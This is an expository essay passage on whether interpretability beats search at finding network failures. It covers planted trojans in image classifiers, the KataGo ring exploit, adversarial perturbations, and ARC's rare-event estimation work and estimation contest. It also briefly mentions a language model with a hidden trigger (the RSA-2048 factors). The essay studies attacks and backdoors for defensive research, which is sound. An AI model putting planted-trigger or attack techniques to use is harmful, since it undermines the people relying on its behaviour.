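Mu and Andreas did the same with a language network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of its units responds to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and makes "contradiction" a more likely output. The first sentence was "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", and they changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The network classified the pair as a contradiction, although the first sentence leaves open whether anyone else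 is cooking. This failure is easier than the image failures to predict without examining the unit, because "nobody" is one of the words most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, which anyone can discover by counting. Mu and Andreas reported individual examples like these without an overall success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted objects, the igloo attack was quite reliable and an attack on street scenes was less so.

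In both studies, the researchers looked inside the network first. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) began with a gradient attack, adjusting the internal values of an image generator until it produced patches that made a ResNet-50 misclassify many different photographs. Because the generator made realistic images, the patches contained shapes that people could describe. Patches that made the network classify bees as flies, for instance, contained colourful balls.

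Such a patch might work because of the balls, or because of some hidden pattern in its pixels. To test this, Casper and colleagues chose a natural object with the same visible feature, a traffic light, and pasted it into a photograph of a bee. The network's classification changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 98% confidence. A photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same hidden pattern as the patch, so the visible feature was probably responsible. The result is evidence of what the network associates with flies, but it doesn't show which parts of the network make the association.

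The published pictures don't show how often this works. For each attack, the paper shows the 6 images out of 50 on which the pasted object most increased the network's confidence in the wrong class, and for most attacks the researchers had tried 10 objects. An object that fooled the network on only 12% of the images could produce all six. The paper describes the evaluation as a proof of concept and says that a more rigorous benchmark was under way.

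### Finding flaws that someone planted

In that benchmark, the right description is known in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by continuing its training on ImageNet with a small share of the images altered or relabelled. Four trojans respond to a patch, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network label a picture "bullfrog". Four respond to a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans or wood grain. The other four respond to an ordinary object, such as a fork, which makes the network label the picture "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects on 31% to 43%.

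The researchers then applied nine methods that construct pictures meant to reveal what triggers a given wrong answer. For each trojan, they showed people the ten best pictures from one method and asked which of eight options they resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. The table shows the average share of people who chose the right trigger for six of the methods and for the combination of all nine.

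| What people saw | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches made by adjusting an image generator's internal values | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patches made by retraining an image generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Natural pictures selected for their similarity to generated patches | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Pictures that strongly activate the output for the wrong class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
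| Patches optimised pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Pictures that strongly activate inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Pictures from all nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

On average, people found the trigger less than half the time with any single method, and combining all nine hardly improved on the best one. Individual results varied widely. With the best method, 98% of people identified the fork, but only 1% did with the closely related method in the second row. No method worked for the style triggers.

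The methods in the first three rows all use gradient attacks, which search for images that produce the wrong answer, with constraints that make the results recognisable to people. The method that relied most on the network's internals did worse. It picked the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most increased the score for the wrong class and made a picture for each. Casper and colleagues suggested that groups of neurons usually recognise a trigger together, and that individual neurons also respond to many irrelevant things. A person can therefore use a search to describe a failure correctly while knowing nothing about the components that cause it.

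They also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Even though the tools were applied to images that already contained the trigger, most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

The benchmark may overstate how well the methods work, because choosing among eight pictures is easier than describing a trigger unprompted. Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, which could make them easier to find than ordinary flaws. But Casper and colleagues cautioned that a low score on 12 trojans in one survey format doesn't prove that a tool is useless.

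*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, removed the multiple choice for part of the task. Entrants had to name the triggers of four further trojans that the organisers had kept secret, using any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. All five entries named the spoon, and two named all four triggers.

One of these two was *TextCAVs* (2024), which tests words instead of drawing pictures. It translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations and uses the gradient to calculate how much a small step in that direction would change the score for a class. It then looks for words to which the network with trojans is sensitive but a clean network is not. The other was a modified version of the retrained image generator, which also used a clean network for comparison and set a new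 record on the original 12 trojans. An engineer looking for an accidental flaw usually has no copy of the network without it, so these results may not fully apply to ordinary debugging.

A person is far less likely to name a potted plant by luck with no list of options than to pick it by luck from a list of eight. But Casper and colleagues concluded that style triggers remain hard to identify, either because current techniques can't interpret them or because people can't recognise them in the pictures. Each style trojan has a simple description, such as "the picture looks like wood grain", so an explanation in human terms can exist even when no available tool helps people find it.

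### A recipe for beating KataGo

The clearest case of people using a description to make a network fail comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A connected group of stones is captured when no empty point is left next to it. The program KataGo combines a neural network with a search over future moves and plays far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used black-box search to train a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into positions that ordinary opponents rarely create and that KataGo badly misjudged, not by playing good Go.

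In the most important strategy, the attacker gets KataGo to build a group of stones that closes into a ring, surrounds the ring from outside, and gradually takes away its remaining empty points while playing elsewhere. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A competent human player would notice the danger in the same position.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy from the adversary and used it without a computer's help. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games. The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never trained against.

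This passes the test of usefulness much more convincingly than the pasted baseball. Go games unfold differently each time, so Pelrine couldn't replay a recorded sequence of moves. He had to recognise when a ring was possible and adapt to KataGo's replies, but he didn't need to know anything about the network's layers or weights. A description of a failure can therefore be usable without being a mechanism claim. The recipe describes what KataGo gets wrong, and it would be just as useful whether the error came from the network's early layers, its late layers or the positions in its training data.

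The recipe also gave little guidance on how to repair KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences. One trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to contain the weakness, and another repeatedly trained a new adversary and then trained KataGo against it. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended program.

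The third defence tested whether convolution caused the failure. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, and this local processing might fail to track a group that closes on itself. Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but new adversaries beat that program too. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may still contribute to the original network's failure.

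Most of the reliable new attacks were further versions of the ring strategy. This counts in favour of the human description, "KataGo misjudges rings", because it covered attacks that nobody had seen when people first formulated it. Someone who knew only the moves of the first games would have had less reason to expect these attacks. The description also held for retrained networks, but engineers couldn't work out from it which change would remove the weakness. Predicting the effect of such a change requires the kind of knowledge that researchers test by intervening on a network's components.

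### Patterns that people cannot recognise

The KataGo recipe shows that a person can explain a failure in human terms without insight into the mechanism behind it. Requiring such an explanation may also exclude people who have that insight, if networks rely on patterns that nobody can put into words.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks do rely on patterns that people don't perceive. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change $\delta$:

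$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Suppose that a feature for the shape of an animal's ears has the value +1 or −1 and the right sign on 90% of images. Its average agreement with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the attacker can lower this by at most 0.3, at least 0.5 remains, so the feature is robust. A feature for a fine texture might have the right sign on 95% of images, which gives 0.9, but an invisible change to the pixels might lower that by 2, making its worst-case agreement −1.1. Training a network only for accuracy favors the texture, because it predicts the label better on ordinary images. The researchers call such features non-robust.

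"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment meant to show that real networks learn predictive patterns that people don't notice. The researchers took each photograph in CIFAR-10, picked a class at random and used a gradient attack to alter the photograph so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these altered pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with their correct labels.

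The new network classified 63.3% of the normal photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. It could have learned very little from the visible contents of its training pictures, because a picture labelled "cat" was about equally likely to show any of the ten classes. The small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs of cats.

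In a second version, the visible contents were misleading because every class had a fixed wrong label. All the dogs, for example, carried the label of the next class on the list. A network that had learned to classify by shape would get almost every normal photograph wrong, but the new network classified 43.7% of them correctly.

On this account, an attack can work by altering a pattern that predicts the class well but that people don't use. A researcher might find the components that detect this pattern and correctly calculate their response to new images, yet be able to describe the pattern only as a table of numbers. That would count as insight under the earlier definition, but it would fail a test that requires someone else to construct the failure from a description in words.

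The experiment does not rule out such descriptions. People had no chance to study the patterns or learn names for them, and a pattern too faint to see in a photograph may be easy to describe once amplified. If the attack combines many small overlaps between features, as accounts based on superposition suggest, people might even recognise each feature separately.

### Shapes that appear when perturbations are averaged

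Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found a way to make some of these patterns visible. They suspected that an attack on a single network contains recognisable features, but that noise hides them and each network has learned only some of them. Averaging attacks on many networks should cancel the noise and combine the features.

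Researchers took 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, and attacked 270 networks using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph. They then averaged the 2,700 resulting perturbations for each photograph. For a photograph of a shark, the average showed the outline of a shark.

Participants saw only the averaged perturbations, rescaled to make them visible, and chose from the 20 classes. With the repeated-step attack of Kurakin and colleagues, they named the original photograph's class 80.7% of the time, against 5% for guessing. The attack was designed to cause any wrong answer instead of a particular one. The averages were also effective attacks. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly, 63.3% after an attack based on a single network and 13.2% after the averaged attack. Averaging the perturbations from two black-box methods, Square Attack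 and the one-pixel attack, produced similar shapes.

People recognised the shark because the perturbation contained an inverted version of it, which reduces the contrast of the shark's identifying features. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. It explains in human terms why the network stops classifying the image as a shark, but not which wrong class it outputs instead. Participants could name the original class but had no way to tell what the network's output would be.

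Attacks aimed at a particular class sometimes added recognisable features of that class. A Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. These effects were subtler, and the researchers chose pairs of similar classes. When the aim is to get a car classified as a snake, attacks on different networks change the picture in different ways, and the changes tend to cancel out when averaged.

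This limits how far the finding can account for the relabelled photographs. Menn and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that the new network may have learned from human-identifiable features in the perturbations. But that training set routinely paired unrelated classes, and they found it hard to get clear shapes for such pairs. Masking doesn't help explain the learning either, because weakening the dog in a picture does not show a network what a cat looks like.

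They also tested whether the recognisable part of a perturbation causes most of the drop in accuracy. Keeping only the changes inside the object's outline reduced accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Keeping only the changes to the background reduced it to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background covers a larger area. This shows that changes to the object reduce accuracy more than changes to its surroundings, but the test doesn't separate the effect of recognisable shapes from that of unrecognisable patterns, because they counted everything inside the outline as recognisable.

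The need for averaging is a serious limitation for anyone trying to explain a single network. An attack on one ResNet-50 looked like noise to people, and another network identified the original class from it only 5.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Averaging over 270 networks produces shapes that reflect what they have in common, but it removes whatever is peculiar to one of them, which may be what a researcher studying that network wants to explain.

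### Concepts without a translation

Whether every failure has a human explanation depends partly on what networks can learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the concepts a machine uses and the concepts people understand as two overlapping sets. People could learn some of the machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort or a good explanation. An alien concept is one that influences what the machine does but that nobody could ever translate into human terms.

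Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that alien concepts play little or no important part, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form and leave the definition of the complexity class to future work. They say interpretability research depends on some version of the principle, so a convincing argument against the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

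Requiring a human explanation for every adversarial example assumes something close to the strong form. The weak form gives much less assurance here, because attackers look for the inputs on which a network behaves most strangely rather than sampling its behaviour at random. These inputs may be concentrated in the part of its behaviour that people can't understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call an explanation explanatorily faithful only if it matches the network's internal steps, not just its outputs. By this standard, the KataGo recipe is not a faithful explanation, no matter how often it wins. The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer are faithful, even when the masks built from them look like static.

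The demand becomes easier to meet if people may use aids. The strong principle allows good explanations, memory devices, cognitive tools and as much time as people need. With a calculator and the matrix $Q$, a patient person could work out an adversarial image for a bilinear digit classifier and explain the purpose of each step. Nobody could do this from a sentence like the one about the baseball. If the examiner allows the calculator, the test no longer excludes knowledge that people can't put into everyday words. But the person then does by hand much of what a program would do, which makes it harder to say what the explanation adds to a search.

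## Beating search at equal compute

A gradient attack computes in a fraction of a second what a patient person could work out with a calculator. An explanation that adds anything to search should at least save work. The criterion could therefore require a researcher to produce failures with less computation than search uses, which people without insight would find harder.

In a fair comparison, both sides attack the same network with the same definition of failure, the same limits on how they may change an input and the same compute budget. The examiner plots the number of failures each side has produced against the computation it has used. Plotting the whole curve is better than comparing the sides at a single budget, because analysis takes a lot of computation before it produces anything.

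### Counting the cost

A convenient unit of compute is the forward pass, one run of the network on one input. A black-box query takes one forward pass. A gradient step equals about three, because a backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass. The researcher also has to count every run used to find the mechanism, including unsuccessful experiments, and the searcher has to count the runs used to tune the attack.

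Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that analysing a network costs 1,000,000 forward passes. Afterwards the researcher can construct each failure for 50 passes, while a search needs 2,000 per failure. After $n$ failures the two sides have spent the same amount if

$$2{,}000\,n = 1{,}000{,}000 + 50\,n$$

which gives $n \approx 512.8$, so the analysis pays for itself with the 513th failure.

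| Budget (forward passes) | Failures found by search | Failures found after analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,025,650 | 512 | 513 |
| 1,100,000 | 550 | 2,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

With a budget of 1,000,000, the analysis looks useless, but with 2,000,000 it looks 20 times better than search. Someone could therefore make either method look better by choosing which budget to report.

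The result also depends on which search the researcher has to beat. Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries per image against ResNet-50, so the analysis would use less compute than search only if the researcher produced at least 43,479 failures. Against VGG-16, the analysis would never use less compute, because Square Attack averaged 31 queries and each guided construction takes 50.

Beating a search is weak evidence of understanding unless the search is the best available and is tuned as carefully as the researcher's own method. On one defended MNIST network, for example, PGD reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. A researcher who reduced it to 10% by studying the network's circuits would have appeared to beat search if PGD had been the only baseline.

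Human labour is the hardest cost to include. Suppose a graphics processor runs 2,000 images a second, and an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as 30 hours of the processor's. Then one hour of the researcher's work costs as much as 216 million forward passes, and including it raises the break-even point in the example from 513 failures to about 111,000. Search takes labour too, but thousands of people can reuse an attack that one team wrote, whereas a circuit analysis usually applies to a single network. Because the exchange rate depends on wages and hardware prices, it is better to report hours of work and computation separately.

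### Matching the accuracy of random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, has the most developed research programme built on a comparison of this kind, though it deals with estimates instead of attacks. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that someone who knows a network's structure can estimate its average output at least as accurately as someone who runs it on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

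The expected squared error from averaging $n$ random runs is the variance of the output divided by $n$. If a network fails on 10% of its inputs, the variance of "fails or doesn't" is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After 10,000 runs the expected squared error is 0.000009, so the estimate is typically wrong by about 0.3 percentage points. Halving that error requires four times as many runs.

The principle says that for every architecture there is an estimator $G$, and for every setting of the weights $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than the weights themselves, such that

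$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the network and $\varepsilon$ sets the budget. The estimator may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and the right-hand side is the error that sampling would have after that many runs. The input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$ to average over. Without the context, the explanation could simply contain the answer. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for every context, so it has to contain some information about how the network works.

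The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not defined formally. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the rule of thumb that an estimator should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tried, out of $2^n$. A sampling estimator would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate $100/2^n$, because it has no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those hundred. It may run the network, even on random inputs, but it can't generalise from the results without such a reason.

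A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* gives the example of a model that chooses between ten numbers. Before any analysis, one might estimate its accuracy at 10%.

ARC uses random sampling as the baseline because it is powerful and works on networks of any structure. Random inputs are probably representative, so the estimate is unlikely to be far off. The conjecture rests on the idea that if a network's average output differs from what a rough argument predicts by more than chance can explain, something in the network's structure must be responsible. If so, an estimator that does worse than sampling has missed part of that structure.

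The principle requires only a match with sampling because some behaviour may have no explanation. Suppose only the first ten bits of the input affect the answer, and the network outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations by accident. The best anyone can do is work through the combinations, which is hardly better than sampling them. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure. In its example, a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate the probability that all three hold. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

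People don't need to be able to read these explanations. The Alignment Research Center imagines them in a formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, with an algorithm to turn them into estimates. This avoids the problem of patterns that people can't put into words, but it also makes "insight" an odd word for what a person gains, since they might have such an explanation without understanding it. The *problem setup* for an AIcrowd contest on the subject distinguishes mechanistic estimation from mechanistic interpretability, which it describes as understanding what neurons represent.

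An explanation might exist but take too much compute to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond how it behaves. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, a true claim about its mechanism would exist, but nobody could derive it from the weights. ARC therefore wants to build up the explanation while the network trains, and one version of the principle limits the compute for this to roughly the amount used for training. This is also a kind of equal-compute accounting, which includes the compute used for analysis.

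### An estimate is not an adversarial example

A person can estimate how often a network fails without being able to produce a single failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible. But the scrambled bits behave as if they were random, so we can easily estimate that output's probability as $2^{-256}$, or about one in $10^{77}$.

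Producing an adversarial image doesn't provide an estimate of how often the network fails either. It shows that the probability of failure is above zero, but not whether the network fails on one image in a thousand or one in a trillion. Because attacks search for unusual inputs, the number of failures they find is weak evidence of how common failures are.

A perfect estimator could be turned into a search. The search would estimate the probability of failure among inputs that start with 0 and among those that start with 1, keep a half with a probability above zero, and repeat this for each following bit until only one input remained. The matching sampling principle doesn't guarantee good enough estimates for this, because it requires accuracy only on average over random contexts, and the search chooses contexts that lead to rare failures. With SHA-256, a sensible estimator would keep giving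 $2^{-256}$ for both halves, which wouldn't show the search which half to keep. An estimator can therefore meet ARC's requirement and still be useless for constructing adversarial examples.

### Estimating rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton tested how well several methods estimate the probability of rare events. They gave three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, random strings of tokens such as hexadecimal characters, English words or pieces of Python code. For each of eight kinds of string, they chose up to 256 target tokens and asked how often the network would give each one the highest logit. They measured the true frequencies by running each network on about 4.3 billion random strings, and kept only tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was then limited to roughly 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling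 to see most of the target tokens even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw strings from an altered distribution in which the target token comes up more often, then weight each string to correct for the change, so a string that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution counts for a thousandth each time it appears. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit and makes those tokens more common, treating each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) moves from string to string by replacing one token at a time, so it can account for tokens that matter only in combination. MHIS adapts a gradient search that other researchers designed to attack language models.

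The other two methods extrapolate from activations, so they can give an estimate even when no sampled input produces the target token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the network's internal values just before the output for 65,536 random strings. It splits each record into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. QLD assumes the two parts are independent, so it combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion synthetic records. Its estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The simpler Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one, and reads the probability from the tail.

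Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. In place of naive sampling's estimates, they used the best constant guess, since sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

| Average loss (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
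|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD (activation extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD (activation extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant (naive sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling, which searches for strings that cause the rare output, performed best. Activation extrapolation, which works from the network's internal values, came second, although one version of it, GLD, was barely better than the constant baseline. Naive sampling came last.

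The budgets were only roughly equal for each token. ITGIS needs backward passes as well as forward ones, and MHIS used 50% more samples than the others, to allow for a warm-up period. QLD uses the same 65,536 records for every target token, while ITGIS and MHIS need new samples for each one. For 256 tokens, ITGIS drew about 16.8 million samples and MHIS about 25.2 million, so QLD used less than half a percent of the computation that either of them did. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They concluded that the two parts of each record aren't really independent, so QLD lost because its assumption about the network's internal values was wrong.

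Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question the scoring. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which anyone using the methods in practice wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu scored unadjusted estimates on the same networks, using a loss that stays finite at zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned zero because it found no string that worked.

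They also proposed a method that works on internal values. It starts with a population of plausible activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, replaces them with varied copies of the rest, and repeats. If half survive each round and it takes 20 rounds to reach the token, the estimated probability is about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did better than all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer networks and tied with QLD on the two-layer network. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate.

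Even when the networks, data and budget are fixed, the ranking depends on how the examiner scores errors. Neither QLD nor the new method produces a string that makes the network output the token. The new method's activations come from a distribution fitted to real activations, and there may be no text that produces them.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center's clearest success over sampling is with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights and random inputs, without running it. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its mean, spread and finer details of its shape, called cumulants. For wide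 networks, this is more accurate than sampling.

The method breaks down as networks get deeper. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd started the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve it. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average value of every unit in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely.

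AIcrowd counts arithmetic operations instead of seconds, so faster hardware gives no advantage. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a fixed minimum for that share. In Phase 1 the networks had 32 layers of 256 units, and the budget allowed about 65,000 forward passes, counting two operations per weight. Contestants could also run computations outside the official counter, which counted against the budget according to elapsed time. For Phase 2 the organisers banned this and listed the loopholes they wanted to close, including compiled code and calculations run while the counter was processing another operation. Even with a single type of network and a purpose-built counter, it was hard to measure every contestant's computation equally.

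Sampling did better in Phase 1 than the organisers had expected. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organisers made the Phase 2 networks four times as wide and half as deep so that methods based on cumulants could compete better, and set a submission deadline of 17 October 2026. The change suits ARC's research aims, but a win for cumulants in Phase 2 would apply to wide, fairly shallow networks and wouldn't overturn the Phase 1 result.

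*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey from August 2026, reports that a method that tracked only means and variances through the layers had a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated mean, and later layers pass it on almost unchanged, so the errors accumulate over 32 layers. Tracking finer details of the distribution helped far less in deep networks than in shallow ones. Knowledge of the network was more useful for directing the sampling. One team calculated roughly which units would always be off, always be on, or could go either way, then used its samples on the uncertain ones. Its method had the lowest raw error of any published.

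The survey covers only methods that contestants published, and its author used a language model to help digest them. The contestants at the top of the public leaderboard published nothing, and their errors were around a hundred times smaller than those of the best published methods. It is therefore unclear how much those contestants knew about the structure of the networks, or whether their results will hold up on new networks.

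In Phase 2, one contestant combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports that an estimate made of three-quarters calculation from the weights and one-quarter sampling scored about 25% below its baseline. Averaging helps when two methods make unrelated errors. For example, if sampling had three times the calculation's squared error, the mixture would have 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75 times the calculation's squared error.

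### Winning without a mechanism and losing with one

The contest also shows how a contestant can win at equal compute without making a claim about the network's mechanism. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports replacing random inputs with a fixed set that covers all directions very evenly, and speeding up the matrix multiplications. The resulting score was 4.2 times better than a reference based on ordinary sampling. The inputs are the same for every network, so choosing them required no knowledge of any particular network. Another contestant gained about 3% by rewriting code to give exactly the same answers with fewer operations.

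Beating today's best search at equal compute is stronger evidence of insight into a network than merely finding a failure, but a better optimiser can do it too. A better step-size schedule or starting pattern can halve the compute needed to find an adversarial example, and the person who discovers it may know nothing about the network's circuits.

An examiner can reduce this problem by testing how much the mechanism claim contributes. Suppose a researcher's program uses a claim about a circuit to decide which parts of an image to change. The examiner runs it again with the same compute limit but with a false claim, such as one that names a different set of units. If it finds failures with just as little compute, its efficiency came from the rest of the program. "Square Attack" reports a similar test, which replaced the attack's squares with scattered pixels, but it tested knowledge about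 convolutional networks in general.

Search can also produce an adversarial example with less compute than an attack based on a true mechanism claim. In the bilinear digit classifier, the eigenvectors of the matrix $Q$ describe exactly how the score depends on 784 pixels. Computing them all takes at least on the order of 784³ operations, or about 480 million. One step of a gradient search takes on the order of 784², or about 615,000. The compute needed for the eigenvectors would therefore cover roughly 784 search steps, enough for seven runs of a 100-step attack. Search is the better choice for a single adversarial image. The eigenvectors are worth computing for an attack on thousands of images, because the same mask works on many of them, or for finding the highest score that any image could reach.

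Mechanism claims have the best chance of beating search where search makes no progress, as with the language model that misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. But an analyst who discovered that trigger still couldn't produce the factors, and so would get no credit on a test that counts only adversarial examples.

### Whether interpretability needs to win

There is a strong case for testing interpretability methods against the best alternatives, because without a baseline it is easy to mistake a tool that does something for one that helps. Casper and colleagues needed a comparison with a simple edge detector to show how badly most highlighting tools located planted trojans. Sparse autoencoder features made GPT-2 small's failures no easier to predict, but this became clear only through comparison with a classifier using raw activations. The Alignment Research Center is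 betting on white-box methods, but it accepts the practical side of this argument and says that people should ultimately use whichever methods perform best.

The usual reply is that understanding has value beyond performance on any one task. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation even after it performed worse, because it could have other uses. If a method estimates how often a network misbehaves, engineers can train the network to lower that estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding failures and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find failures, so training with it might reduce the probability of failures that no search can find.

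Phase 2 of the Alignment Research Center's contest offers $80,000 for the best scores and a separate $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. According to the center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the $20,000 goes to the method that most improves understanding of the problem, and the judges are less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

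The reply works best when, as with Wu and Hilton, it names something else that the understanding should make possible, because others can then test that too. If a researcher says only that understanding is valuable in itself, no comparison can count against the explanation. But if the only comparison is finding failures, a true account of a network can lose to a program built without any knowledge of it. The researcher could fairly ask for a test that the program can't pass by trying more inputs, such as predicting what the network would do if an engineer removed one of its layers.

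## Testing knowledge of the mechanism itself

A person can know exactly where a network fails without knowing what inside it causes the failures. The Go player who beat KataGo with a recipe was in this position. A toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this gap. It has six components and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Component 1 copies $x_2$, and components 2 and 3 both copy $x_1$. Components 4 and 5 output 1 if the inputs differ, and component 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components do. Components 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do 4 and 5, so the network's output always equals $x_2$.

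Suppose an engineer wanted the network to output 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The network then fails only on (1, 0), as anyone can discover by trying all four inputs. The table shows what happens if the engineer removes a component by fixing its output at 0.

| Component removed | What the network now outputs | Inputs on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | $x_2$ | (1, 0) |
| 1 | Always 0 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
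| 2 | 1 if the inputs differ | (1, 1) |
| 4 | $x_1$ | (0, 1) |
| 6 | $x_2$ | (1, 0) |

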